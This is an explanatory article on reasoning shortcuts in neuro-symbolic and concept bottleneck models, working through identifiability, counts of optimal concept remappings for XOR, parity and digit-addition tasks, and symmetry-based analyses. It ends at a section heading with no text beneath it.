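# Reasoning shortcuts and the identifiability of latent concepts

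## Background: predicting through concepts, and what it means to identify them

Some machine-learning models make predictions in two steps. They first extract from an input, such as a photograph, a small set of concepts that people have names for, and then predict from those concepts alone. Researchers build such models so that a person can read, check and correct the concepts. This assumes that the concept named "pedestrian" inside the model tracks pedestrians. But a model can predict every training label correctly from wrongly assigned concepts, and researchers call such an assignment a reasoning shortcut.

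The standard example is a car with a dashcam that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. The training data pair each image with the right action but don't label what is in the image. Suppose the trained model mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians. Both mean stop, so the car still acts correctly. This can happen even when the rule is correct, the labels are clean, and the images cover every combination of pedestrians and lights. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) considers using the same concepts in an ambulance, with an extra rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. If the model then mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the ambulance drives on. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that the error surfaces only later, in tasks that reuse the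 concepts.

### The two-part model

The first part of the model is the concept extractor, a neural network that maps an input *x* to a probability distribution over learned concepts, written *c*. The second part is the inference layer, written β, which maps concepts to a label *y*. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on reasoning shortcuts, put numbers to the driving case. For one image the extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. An inference layer that works with probabilities adds up the probability of every combination of concepts that leads to a given label:

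$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

The car may go only if there is no red light and no pedestrian. If the concepts are independent given the image, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people write the inference layer in advance as logical rules, such as traffic law, and only the extractor learns. To make the logic trainable, some designs use probabilities, as above, and others use fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. When the extractor is certain of its concepts, all these designs agree with ordinary logic. Training normally uses only labels, because annotating each image with its concepts is expensive. The concepts are therefore hidden variables, which the model computes but the training data do not contain.

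A concept bottleneck model also predicts only through its concepts, but it usually learns the inference layer from data. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one model that grades the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays using ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that recognises 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both learned from images with concept labels as well as final labels. Collecting concept labels for every image is costly (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026), and some later variants do without them.

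Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, treat both kinds of model as a pair of functions, a concept extractor and an inference layer. Supplying rules fixes the inference layer and also names the concepts. If a traffic rule contains the word "pedestrian", whichever extractor output feeds that slot is called "pedestrian", even if it doesn't track pedestrians. When the model learns its own inference layer and nobody labels the concepts, the outputs have no names, and a person has to match them to familiar concepts after training.

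### Where inputs and labels come from

We need to define the right concepts before we can call a concept wrong. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues does this by describing how the data arise. Each example begins with ground-truth concepts, written *g*, which are discrete properties of the scene, such as whether a pedestrian or a red light is present. Style covers everything else that affects the image, such as the weather or the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Concepts and style together produce the input, but only the concepts produce the label, through the true inference layer β*.

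MNIST-Addition, a common test task, has the same structure. Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits. The digits are the ground-truth concepts and the handwriting is the style. An untidy 4 and a neat 4 look different but add the same amount to the sum.

Two assumptions usually accompany this picture. The first is that the input shows its ground-truth concepts unambiguously, so that some extractor could identify them without error. The second is that each combination of concepts determines one label. Digit addition meets both, but real driving footage may fail the first, since a parked van can hide a pedestrian. The 2026 overview reverses the first arrow, so that it runs from inputs to concepts. This allows a looser requirement, that the concepts retain everything in the input that is relevant to the label, without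 assuming that each image determines its concepts with certainty.

The support is the set of ground-truth concept combinations that occur in the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, that combination lies outside the support, and no training label directly constrains what the model does with it.

### Identifiability

Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the hidden variables may remain open. Statisticians call a model identifiable when they do not. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the classical definition for a model with parameters θ. Two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations must be equal:

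$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

Identifiability is a property of the model, and a better fitting procedure cannot supply it where it is missing. For hidden variables, it means that any two models with the same observable distribution must have the same hidden variables, up to an equivalence, which is a list of changes agreed beforehand to be harmless.

Suppose a factory has two machines, one that stamps a circle on each part it makes and one that stamps a square. A buyer sees only the parts, 30 per cent of which have circles. Machine 1 may stamp the circles and make 30 per cent of the parts, or machine 2 may, and the buyer can't tell which from any number of parts. But both descriptions sort the parts into the same two groups and differ only in how they number them, so the model is identifiable up to renaming. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability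 of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, describe the same freedom, known as label swapping, in statistical models with discrete hidden classes. A model with *r* classes can number them in *r*! ways, all of which yield the same distribution of observations. Allman and her co-authors consider identifiability up to such a permutation largely sufficient in practice, at least for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable.

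Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer simulates coin tosses by drawing a hidden number *z* from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads whenever *z* is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 50. Someone who sees only heads and tails can learn the ratio and nothing more about either number, so there is no point in interpreting a fitted μ by itself. However, if parameters that differ only in the scale of *z* are treated as equivalent, the model is identifiable, because the ratio is all there is to know. Researchers in independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, routinely accept an unknown scale.

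In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) use the task to determine which differences between models the equivalence should ignore. A model is good enough for a task if every equally good fit gives the same result on that task. They find this standard easier to defend than recovering the "true" factors, which assumes that the factors exist and that the model includes the process that generated the data. The assumption is fairly mild for pedestrians and red lights, since a person can look at the image and check.

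In the driving case, the observable quantities are the image and the action. The correct extractor and the one that swaps pedestrians with red lights lead to the same action for every image but detect different concepts in it, so the action labels do not identify the concepts. Which changes to the concepts are harmless depends on the kind of model. A neuro-symbolic predictor has to get each concept exactly right because its fixed rules refer to concepts by name. In a concept bottleneck model, reordering the concepts or relabelling them one-to-one is harmless, provided the learned inference layer undoes the change. Bortolotti and colleagues call this condition having the intended semantics.

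Disentanglement, a term that often appears alongside identifiability, means that each learned variable depends on exactly one true factor, though some papers define it more strictly than others. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) requires only that each learned variable encode information about at most one factor. Bortolotti and colleagues require that it equal one ground-truth concept up to an invertible change. A learned concept that records only whether the first digit is odd meets the first requirement but not the second, because 3 and 7 produce the same value and the digit can't be recovered from it. *GlanceNets* (2022) similarly treats alignment with a user's own concepts as strictly stronger than disentanglement.

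"Architectural disentanglement" means building the network so that the extractor processes each object, such as each digit image, separately. This prevents the extractor from swapping the first digit with the second, but does not by itself stop it from reading every 4 as a 5.

### Accurate labels, accurate concepts and recoverable concepts

Koh and colleagues measure task accuracy, which is the accuracy of the final prediction, separately from concept accuracy, which compares the extractor's output with the true concepts and averages over them. Neither measures whether renaming the learned concepts would recover the true ones. For the driving rule, we can distinguish these three properties by comparing a correct extractor with one that swaps the two concepts and one that merges them.

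| Extractor | Output for a pedestrian alone | Output for a red light alone | Output for both | Actions under the driving rule | Does renaming repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pedestrian | red light | both | all correct | no repair needed |
| Swapping | red light | pedestrian | both | all correct | yes |
| Merging | red light | red light | red light | all correct | no |

The swapping extractor is wrong about both concepts whenever exactly one of them is present, but it still gives different outputs for different combinations of concepts, so exchanging the two names corrects it. The merging extractor gives the same output for a lone pedestrian as for a lone red light, so no renaming can recover which one was present.

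Concept accuracy can rank the merging extractor above the swapping extractor, even though only the swapping extractor is repairable. Suppose that 30 per cent of scenes contain only a red light, 2 per cent contain only a pedestrian, and the rest contain neither. The swapping extractor is then wrong in 32 per cent of scenes and the merging extractor in 2 per cent.

Renaming also requires images with known concepts, to find out which name belongs to which learned concept. If each learned concept is a one-to-one relabelling of one true concept, a standard matching procedure recovers the correspondence exactly, as Bortolotti and colleagues note. Marconato and colleagues warn against counting on this in their 2026 overview, since an extractor that learns without concept labels is unlikely to arrive at such a relabelling by chance.

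### What depends on getting the concepts right

None of this matters to a user who wants only correct actions on familiar roads under the original rule. According to the same overview, a shortcut doesn't reduce label accuracy, and in most designs the output still complies with the rules. But people usually add a layer of concepts for other reasons.

One use of concepts is explanation. When the car with swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian, its explanation cites a red light that is not there. *GlanceNets* counts a representation as interpretable only if its meanings are close enough to the user's for the two to communicate. Renaming the concepts would make the swapping car's explanations true, but the merging car's explanations would stay ambiguous whatever names it used.

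Concept bottleneck models also allow interventions. A radiologist who sees that the model's "bone spur" is an artefact of the x-ray can overwrite that value, and the inference layer then recomputes the grade. Changing a concept's value can also show whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no narrowing of the joint, though not what would happen if the knee itself changed. Koh and colleagues do not expect meaningful results from interventions when the predicted concepts fail to match the true ones. In the driving example, the car that swaps pedestrians and red lights has stopped for a pedestrian but displays "red light". A passenger sees that there is no red light and correctly deletes it, which leaves neither concept active, so the car drives on despite the pedestrian.

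Reuse in new tasks carries the same risk, as with the ambulance, and can also spread the error. The 2026 overview describes further training that adds stop signs, which also require the car to stop. The extractor may then learn to equate stop signs with a "red light" concept whose meaning was already corrupt.

Verification also suffers, though less visibly. Engineers can use automated reasoning to check a model against a requirement such as "never go when there is a pedestrian". Since nobody can write "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, the check relies on a trained extractor to detect pedestrians. If that extractor swaps the two concepts, the ambulance's rules still forbid it to go whenever the concept named "pedestrian" is active, so the proof is valid even though the ambulance drives at the person in the road.

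## What a reasoning shortcut is and how shortcuts are counted

The car that swaps pedestrians with red lights has nothing more to learn from its training labels, because it already predicts all of them correctly. Marconato and colleagues built their 2023 definition of a reasoning shortcut on this situation. During training, a typical neuro-symbolic predictor maximises the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label over the *N* training examples:

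$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x).$$

A reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that reaches the maximum of this quantity even though its distribution over concepts differs from the true one. An extractor that gets the concepts wrong and falls short of the maximum is not a shortcut, since longer training or more examples might still correct it.

Machine-learning researchers already used the word "shortcut" for a different problem, in which a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, often one introduced by selective sampling. For example, a classifier may detect a disease from text printed on an x-ray because that text happens to go with the diagnosis in the training scans. The classifier makes mistakes on scans where the correlation doesn't hold, and training on such scans can fix the problem.

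A reasoning shortcut needs no such correlation. Suppose each image shows two handwritten bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Logicians call this rule exclusive or (XOR). If the training set contains all four combinations equally often and has no wrong labels, neither bit alone carries any information about the label, so there is no spurious correlation to exploit. But an extractor that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right. It also gets XOR right on new images, and fails only when someone reuses its concepts for another purpose, such as adding the bits.

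### From a network to a finite map

A neural network accepts any image, and its weights can take infinitely many values, so nobody can count faulty extractors one by one. The 2023 paper makes the problem finite by considering only what the extractor outputs for each combination of true concepts. The XOR task has four combinations: 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 01 means the first bit is 0 and the second is 1.

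The argument starts from the assumption that concepts *g* and style *s* produce the image through an invertible function, *x* = *f*(*g*, *s*). Each image then shows exactly one combination, so the images fall into four groups. Averaging the extractor's output over all the images in a group gives the concept remapping, written α:

$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\, p(c \mid f(g,s)) \,\big].$$

For each true combination, α gives a distribution over learned combinations. A perfect extractor's remapping is the identity, so 00 goes to 00, 01 to 01, and so on.

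Now suppose that α(01) puts all its probability on 10. An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if each of them equals 1, so the extractor must output 10 with certainty for practically every image of 01, whatever the handwriting. A remapping that sends each true combination to exactly one learned combination therefore determines the extractor's output on practically every training image. Conversely, any extractor that is certain of its concepts and unaffected by style has exactly one such remapping. These remappings therefore correspond one-to-one with the outputs of such extractors, but not with their weights, because many settings of the weights can compute the same outputs.

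The correspondence fails when α is uncertain. If α(00) is half 00 and half 11, the extractor might give each a probability of one half on every image of 00, or it might classify the neat half of the images as 00 and the untidy half as 11, with certainty. Both extractors always give the correct XOR label. The count includes only deterministic shortcuts, which map each true combination to a single learned one, so it excludes both of these.

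It remains to decide which maps fit the labels. Since each combination of concepts determines one label, the log-likelihood has a maximum of zero, the logarithm of 1, and the model reaches it only by giving probability 1 to the correct label of every training image. Under a deterministic remapping, an image that shows *g* receives the label β\*(α(*g*)), while its correct label is β\*(*g*). The model is therefore optimal exactly when

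$$\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues use "reasoning shortcut" for the remapping α rather than the extractor. They count any α that meets this condition, other than the identity, as a shortcut, even one that is correct on everything in the support and wrong only on combinations that never occur in training.

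Counting shortcuts now means going through the possible maps and checking each one:

$$\text{number of shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\Big\} - 1.$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor's architecture can produce, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of optima. One of them is the identity, the correct solution, so we subtract 1 to get the number of shortcuts.

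The number of deterministic shortcuts is the same for probabilistic and fuzzy-logic designs, because they agree whenever the extractor is certain of its concepts. It is also the same for designs that penalise the network for breaking the rules, because a deterministic shortcut breaks none and so has a penalty of zero. Switching between these designs therefore can't remove a deterministic shortcut.

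### Counting by hand

In the two-bit XOR task, α can send each of the four combinations to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. The rules divide the combinations into two classes, {00, 11} with label 0 and {01, 10} with label 1, and a map is optimal if it keeps every combination within its class. Each combination then has two choices, which gives 2⁴ = 16 optima. The table lists all 16, and each cell gives the learned combinations for 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order.

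| | 01 and 10 kept | 01 and 10 exchanged | Both read as 01 | Both read as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00 and 11 kept** | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 10, 01, 11 | 00, 01, 01, 11 | 00, 10, 10, 11 |
| **00 and 11 exchanged** | 11, 01, 10, 00 | 11, 10, 01, 00 | 11, 01, 01, 00 | 11, 10, 10, 00 |
| **Both read as 00** | 00, 01, 10, 00 | 00, 10, 01, 00 | 00, 01, 01, 00 | 00, 10, 10, 00 |
| **Both read as 11** | 11, 01, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 01, 11 | 11, 01, 01, 11 | 11, 10, 10, 11 |

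The top left cell is the identity, and the other 15 are shortcuts. The second cell of the second row is the extractor that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The extractor in the third cell of the third row outputs 00 when the bits agree and 01 when they differ, so it computes the label itself and outputs it as the second bit.

The same reasoning works for any task in which all combinations occur in training and the architecture places no restriction on α. If a label class contains *M* combinations, each of them can go to any of the *M*, independently of the others, which gives *M*ᴹ possibilities. Multiplying over the classes gives the number of optima. With *C_y* for the class of combinations that have label *y*, this is

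$$\prod_{y} |C_y|^{|C_y|}.$$

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derived this product in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* and concluded that labels alone can identify the concepts only if every class has a single member. Few tasks meet that condition, because there are usually many more combinations of concepts than labels.

For the driving rule, only one combination means go (no pedestrian and no red light) and three mean stop. The product is 1¹ × 3³ = 27, so there are 26 shortcuts, including the swapping and merging extractors from the previous section. The count grows very fast. For a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, the 2023 paper reports a class of 280 combinations that all make the car stop, and that class alone contributes a factor of 280²⁸⁰, a number with 686 digits.

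A large count doesn't by itself mean that a trained model will be badly wrong. A map that misreads one rare combination adds as much to the count as a map that misreads every combination, and the formula doesn't account for how likely training is to produce either.

### Four causes of shortcuts

Four things in the counting formula affect the total, and Marconato and colleagues identify them as the causes of shortcuts. They are the rules β\*, the support, the training objective (which determines the condition an optimal map must meet), and the extractor's architecture (which determines the set 𝒜). Changing any one of them changes the count for two-bit XOR.

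| Change to the task | Cause it acts on | Choices for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Optima | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Model must also predict the AND of the bits | rules | 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Training data never show 11 | support | 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 | 32 | 31 |
| Training data include the concept label for 00 | objective | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Model must also reconstruct the image | objective | 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 3 |
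| One shared extractor reads each bit separately | architecture | not independent | 2 | 1 |

**Rules.** Suppose a model has to predict both the XOR and the AND of two bits, where AND is 1 only if both bits are 1. A map then counts only if it satisfies the rules of both tasks. AND separates 00 from 11, which XOR alone cannot do, so the classes are now {00}, {11} and {01, 10}. The last two inputs stay together because swapping the bits changes neither label. The four optima are the top row of the grid. The two labels together give the same information as the sum of the bits, so training on the sum would give the same count.

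A designer can also add constraints to the rules of a single task. In the driving case, the overview suggests adding a rule that red and green lights are never on together. If pedestrians and green lights appear together in the data, this rule makes it harder for the model to confuse red lights with pedestrians. But this approach requires a further constraint that is true, and a designer can't add one to the rules of addition without changing what addition means.

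If 11 is outside the support of the training data, meaning that no training image shows it, then no label constrains α(11), and α can map 11 to any of the four combinations. This doubles the number of optima to 32, counting maps defined on all four combinations, including 11. Three of the 31 shortcuts read 00, 01 and 10 correctly and misread only 11, so no test on images like those in the training set would reveal them.

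If we counted only what happens on the three combinations in the data, we would find 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 optima, and removing data would appear to cut the number of shortcuts from 15 to 7. According to the overview, an analysis by He and Li (2025) counts only the shortcuts that affect concepts within the training distribution, so its totals can be lower for the same task.

**Objective.** Concept labels add a second goal to training, since the model now has to predict the labelled concepts as well as the final label. If the images of 00 come with both bits labelled, α(00) must be 00, and half of the optima disappear. In general, if *ν_y* combinations in the class of label *y* have concept labels, the number of optima is

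$$\prod_{y} |C_y|^{|C_y| - \nu_y}.$$

For XOR, this count falls to 1 only when all four combinations are labelled, because each unlabelled combination still has two choices. Marconato and colleagues therefore warn that the amount of labelling needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

Reconstruction changes the training objective without requiring extra labels. A second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the image from the learned concepts and a separate set of style variables, with a penalty for differences from the original. If the extractor outputs 00 for images of both 00 and 11, the decoder cannot determine which to produce. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires α to be injective, meaning that it never maps two true combinations to the same learned one. This result assumes that the style variables carry only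 style. If they could also carry the bits, the decoder could rebuild the image even if α mapped both combinations to the same one.

With reconstruction, optima can only permute the members of a class, so a class of *M* members contributes a factor of *M*! instead of *M*ᴹ. XOR then has 2! × 2! = 4 optima, shown in the top left quarter of the grid. The three shortcuts exchange the two bits, flip both bits, or do both, so renaming the concepts would repair any of them. Predicting AND as well as XOR, without reconstruction, also leaves four optima, but two of them merge 01 with 10, which no renaming can undo. Shortcuts can therefore differ in severity even when the counts are equal. Combining reconstruction with predicting AND leaves only the identity and the map that exchanges the two bits.

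Reconstruction also makes concept labels go further. With both in place, the number of optima is

$$\prod_{y} (|C_y| - \nu_y)!$$

so it is enough to label all but one combination in each class. Labels for 00 and 01 leave four optima on their own, but only the identity if the model must also reconstruct the image, because 11 and 10 then have nowhere else to go.

**Architecture.** So far the extractor has looked at both bits at once and could produce any of the 256 maps. Suppose instead a single network reads each bit separately and applies the same function *a* to both, so that α(*g*₁, *g*₂) = (*a*(*g*₁), *a*(*g*₂)). There are four functions from one bit to one bit: keep it, flip it, always output 0, and always output 1. The two constant functions make the learned bits equal in every image, which gives the wrong label for 01 and 10. Keeping and flipping both preserve XOR, so there are two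 optima, and flipping is the only shortcut.

This last shortcut is easy to remove in other ways. If the model must also predict AND, flipping fails because it turns 11 into 00. A concept label for any single combination also rules out flipping, but with an unrestricted extractor the same label leaves seven shortcuts. Reconstruction doesn't rule out flipping, since a flipped bit contains as much information as the original.

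### Three bits and ten digits

With a third bit, the label becomes the parity of the bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The eight combinations split evenly between the two labels. An unrestricted extractor can produce 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, maps, of which 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 are optimal. Reconstruction reduces the number to 4! × 4! = 576. Unlike in the two-bit task, renaming would not repair most of these. Only 24 amount to reordering the bits and flipping an even number of them. In each of the others, at least one extracted bit depends on more than one true bit.

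A shared extractor works much better with three bits than with two, because only the identity remains. The 2023 paper shows this from two training combinations. For 000, the model computes the XOR of three copies of *a*(0), which equals *a*(0), and the label requires it to be 0. For 001, the two copies of *a*(0) cancel and the label is 1, so *a*(1) must be 1. Flipping every bit preserves parity only when the number of bits is even, so it is a shortcut for two bits but not for three.

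The three-bit task has no shortcuts because the extractor processes each bit separately and uses the same network for all three. If each bit had its own network, α would apply three separate functions. The extractor would still be architecturally disentangled, since each learned bit would depend only on the corresponding true bit. But it could flip two bits and keep the third, which leaves the parity unchanged. There are three ways to choose the pair, so with the identity there are four optima. Marconato and colleagues' definition of disentanglement allows a separate function for each concept, but their calculation for this XOR task uses a single shared one.

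The same effect is larger in digit addition. If all 100 pairs of digits occur in training, an unrestricted extractor has about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ optima, while a shared extractor has only one. This is because the pairs include equal digits. For a pair of 7s, the model must satisfy *a*(7) + *a*(7) = 14, so *a*(7) = 7. The same reasoning determines the other nine digits.

Without those pairs, sharing is not enough. The 2023 paper also studies a version of the task that never pairs an even digit with an odd one. It uses the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 for the even digits, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9 for the odd ones. Let *t* be the model's reading of 8. Because 4 + 8 = 12, the model must read 4 as 12 − *t*. The other sums then require it to read 6 as *t* − 2, 0 as 8 − *t* and 2 as 10 − *t*. These readings are all digits only when *t* is a whole number from 3 to 8, so there are six solutions.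 The odd digits also have six, which makes 36 optima, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. The paper reports seven solutions on each side and 49 in total, but only six satisfy all four equations. Its practical conclusion still holds that concept labels for one even and one odd digit, such as 4 and 9, are enough to determine the other eight.

Extra tasks vary in how much they help. In an example from the 2026 overview, the training data contain only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a shared extractor reads the digits. Ignoring how it reads the six digits that never appear, the extractor can read 4 and 5 in ten ways that add up to 9, and 3 and 2 in six ways that add up to 5, which makes 60 optima. If the model must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second, 5 × 3 = 15 remain. If the extra task is to predict the product instead, only 2 × 2 = 4 remain.

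Predicting the sum and the product together still leaves a shortcut, although the overview states that it leaves none. A model that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets the correct sum of 9 and product of 20. Predicting the sum, the product and the comparison together removes every shortcut. So does adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the original data. The first sum determines how the model reads 5, and therefore 4, and the second then determines how it reads 3 and 2.

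### Counting by computer

A designer could check a task for shortcuts before building a model, because the counting formula uses only the rules, the combinations in the data, any planned concept labels and the structure of the extractor. The check is difficult because there are so many maps. With *k* yes-or-no concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations, and a map can send each one to any of the 2ᵏ, so four concepts already give 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, maps. The product formula avoids listing them, but it applies only when the architecture is unrestricted. Marconato and colleagues found no compact formula for a disentangled extractor.

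Bortolotti and colleagues released the tool countrss in 2024 as part of rsbench, a suite of test tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. The tool represents a map as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true value and a column for each learned value. A 1 means that the map sends that row's true value to that column's learned value. The tool then writes a logical formula over the table's entries. The formula requires each row to contain exactly one 1, so that the table describes a map, and requires the map to give the correct label for every combination in the support. Each way of filling in the table that satisfies the formula is one optimal map.

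For two-bit XOR with a shared extractor, we can write the formula by hand. Let *p* be the learned value for a true 0, and *q* the learned value for a true 1. The combinations 00 and 11 impose no constraint, since any bit XORed with itself is 0. The combinations 01 and 10 both require *p* and *q* to differ. The formula therefore has two solutions. The first is the identity, with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1. The second flips the bits, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.

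Model counting is the task of counting the solutions of a logical formula, and computer scientists have developed general-purpose programs for it. Exact counting is too slow for most practical tasks, so countrss uses an approximate counter called ApproxMC. The user chooses a margin of error and a confidence level, and ApproxMC returns an estimate that lies within that margin of the true count with at least that probability.

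The method assumes a disentangled extractor, an important restriction that Marconato and colleagues note in the overview. With ten yes-or-no concepts and a separate network for each, the formula needs ten two-by-two tables, for a total of 40 variables. An unrestricted extractor needs a single 1,024-by-1,024 table, which has more than a million variables, far more than current solvers can handle. A designer who only needs to know whether any shortcut exists doesn't need a full count. The overview describes a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) that checks directly whether the intended map is the only one that satisfies the constraints.

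## Shortcuts that come from symmetries of the rules

The shortcut that flips both bits in the XOR task comes from a symmetry of the rules, a relabelling of concept values that always turns one solution into another. If every shortcut came from a symmetry, the alternatives would all be the same solution with its concept values relabelled, and a designer could find them by studying the rules. Whether every shortcut does come from a symmetry depends on the task and on which relabellings we allow.

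### Shortcuts as solutions to a constraint problem

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which variables must be given values that satisfy a set of constraints, as in sudoku. Here the variables are the network's outputs, the values are concept labels, and the constraints come from the rules and the training data. A mapping φ gives each output a label. The paper counts the mappings that satisfy every constraint, and each of these except the intended one is a shortcut.

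Their first example has four outputs, *n*₀ to *n*₃, and four labels, 0 to 3. We can think of *n*₀ as the network's response to images of the digit 0, and so on. Training shows a 0 with a 3, and a 1 with a 2, and gives only the sum:

$$\varphi(n_0) + \varphi(n_3) = 3, \qquad \varphi(n_1) + \varphi(n_2) = 3.$$

Takemura and colleagues mainly consider bijections, mappings that use each label exactly once. There are four choices for *n*₀, and each determines *n*₃. The remaining two labels can go to *n*₁ and *n*₂ in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 valid bijections. Listing the labels from *n*₀ to *n*₃, the intended bijection is (0, 1, 2, 3). One of the seven shortcuts is (0, 2, 1, 3), which reads every 1 as a 2 and vice versa.

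In digit tasks like this one, φ is the shared extractor's function *a* from the previous section, not the remapping α built from it. For the task that never pairs an even digit with an odd one, Takemura and colleagues find 35 shortcuts when mappings may reuse labels. Their count agrees with the 36 solutions worked out above, not with the 49 in the 2023 paper.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, had already set up a similar problem, with one variable for each cluster of images that show the same symbol. They prove that enough training data can make the concept error as small as desired exactly when the problem has a single solution. If there are several solutions, which differ on *d* of the *L* symbols, and all symbols are equally common, the expected error with unlimited data is at most *d*/*L*. In the four-digit example the solutions differ on every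 digit, so the bound is 4/4, which is the largest possible error.

The variables can also be the concepts in a single scene. For an XOR label of 1, the variables are the two bits and the solutions are the label class, 01 and 10, so the true combination has one alternative. Counting the solutions for one scene does not count the remappings, because a remapping α has to choose a learned combination for each of the four true ones. The same task therefore has 15 shortcuts α.

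Counting only bijective shortcuts can miss others. MNIST-Half, a benchmark task with the digits 0 to 4, uses the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums determine how the model reads 0 and 1. It can then read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both wrong readings give two different digits the same label, so the task has two shortcuts and neither is bijective. Counting only bijections is therefore enough only if something else, such as a reconstruction objective, keeps the network from merging digits in this way.

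### Swaps, rotations and missing symmetries

In the four-digit example, swapping the labels 1 and 2 turns the intended mapping into a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if swapping two labels never turns one valid bijection into another. Every shortcut-free task has this property, since a swap that gave another valid bijection would produce a second solution.

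The converse fails. Their counterexample has three outputs and the labels 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require each output's label to be one more than the label before it, with 0 following 2:

$$\varphi(n_1) \equiv \varphi(n_0) + 1, \qquad \varphi(n_2) \equiv \varphi(n_1) + 1 \pmod 3.$$

The valid mappings are the intended one, (0, 1, 2), and two shortcuts, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The shortcuts satisfy the constraints because rotating all three labels together preserves their cyclic order. Exchanging any two labels reverses that order and breaks the constraints. For example, exchanging 0 and 1 in the intended mapping gives (1, 0, 2), but the label after 1 should be 2.

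The even–odd digit task behaves the same way. Its only bijective shortcut adds 5 to every digit and drops any tens digit, so 0 becomes 5, 4 becomes 9 and 8 becomes 3. The sum 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1, and 4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3, so both labels stay correct. This mapping differs from the correct one on all ten digits, and checking one swap at a time would miss it.

To include rotations and other rearrangements, Takemura and colleagues define the automorphism group of a task as the set of all permutations of the labels that turn every valid bijection into a valid bijection. The orbit of a mapping is the set of mappings that these permutations can turn it into. In the modulo-3 task, the group has three permutations, which leave the labels unchanged, rotate them by one, or rotate them by two, and all three solutions form one orbit.

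The eight solutions of the four-digit task also form one orbit. The task's symmetry group consists of the eight digit permutations that map each of the pairs {0, 3} and {1, 2}, which both sum to 3, to itself or to the other. Takemura and colleagues call only the modulo-3 task "single-orbit" and attribute the eight solutions to the lack of any constraint between the two pairs of outputs. This missing constraint explains why the four-digit task needs more labels to repair, but symmetry still accounts for all of its shortcuts.

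A task can also have several solutions and no symmetry. Suppose we add the constraint φ(*n*₀) ≠ 2 to the modulo-3 task. This removes (2, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). Rotating by one turns the first into the second, but turns the second into the excluded mapping. Rotating by two turns the second into the first, but turns the first into the excluded mapping. A symmetry has to work on every solution, so only the permutation that changes nothing is left, and the group is trivial even though a shortcut remains. A trivial group only guarantees that no symmetry connects two different solutions. Finding general conditions that guarantee a unique solution is still an open problem.

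### How hard it is to find and remove shortcuts

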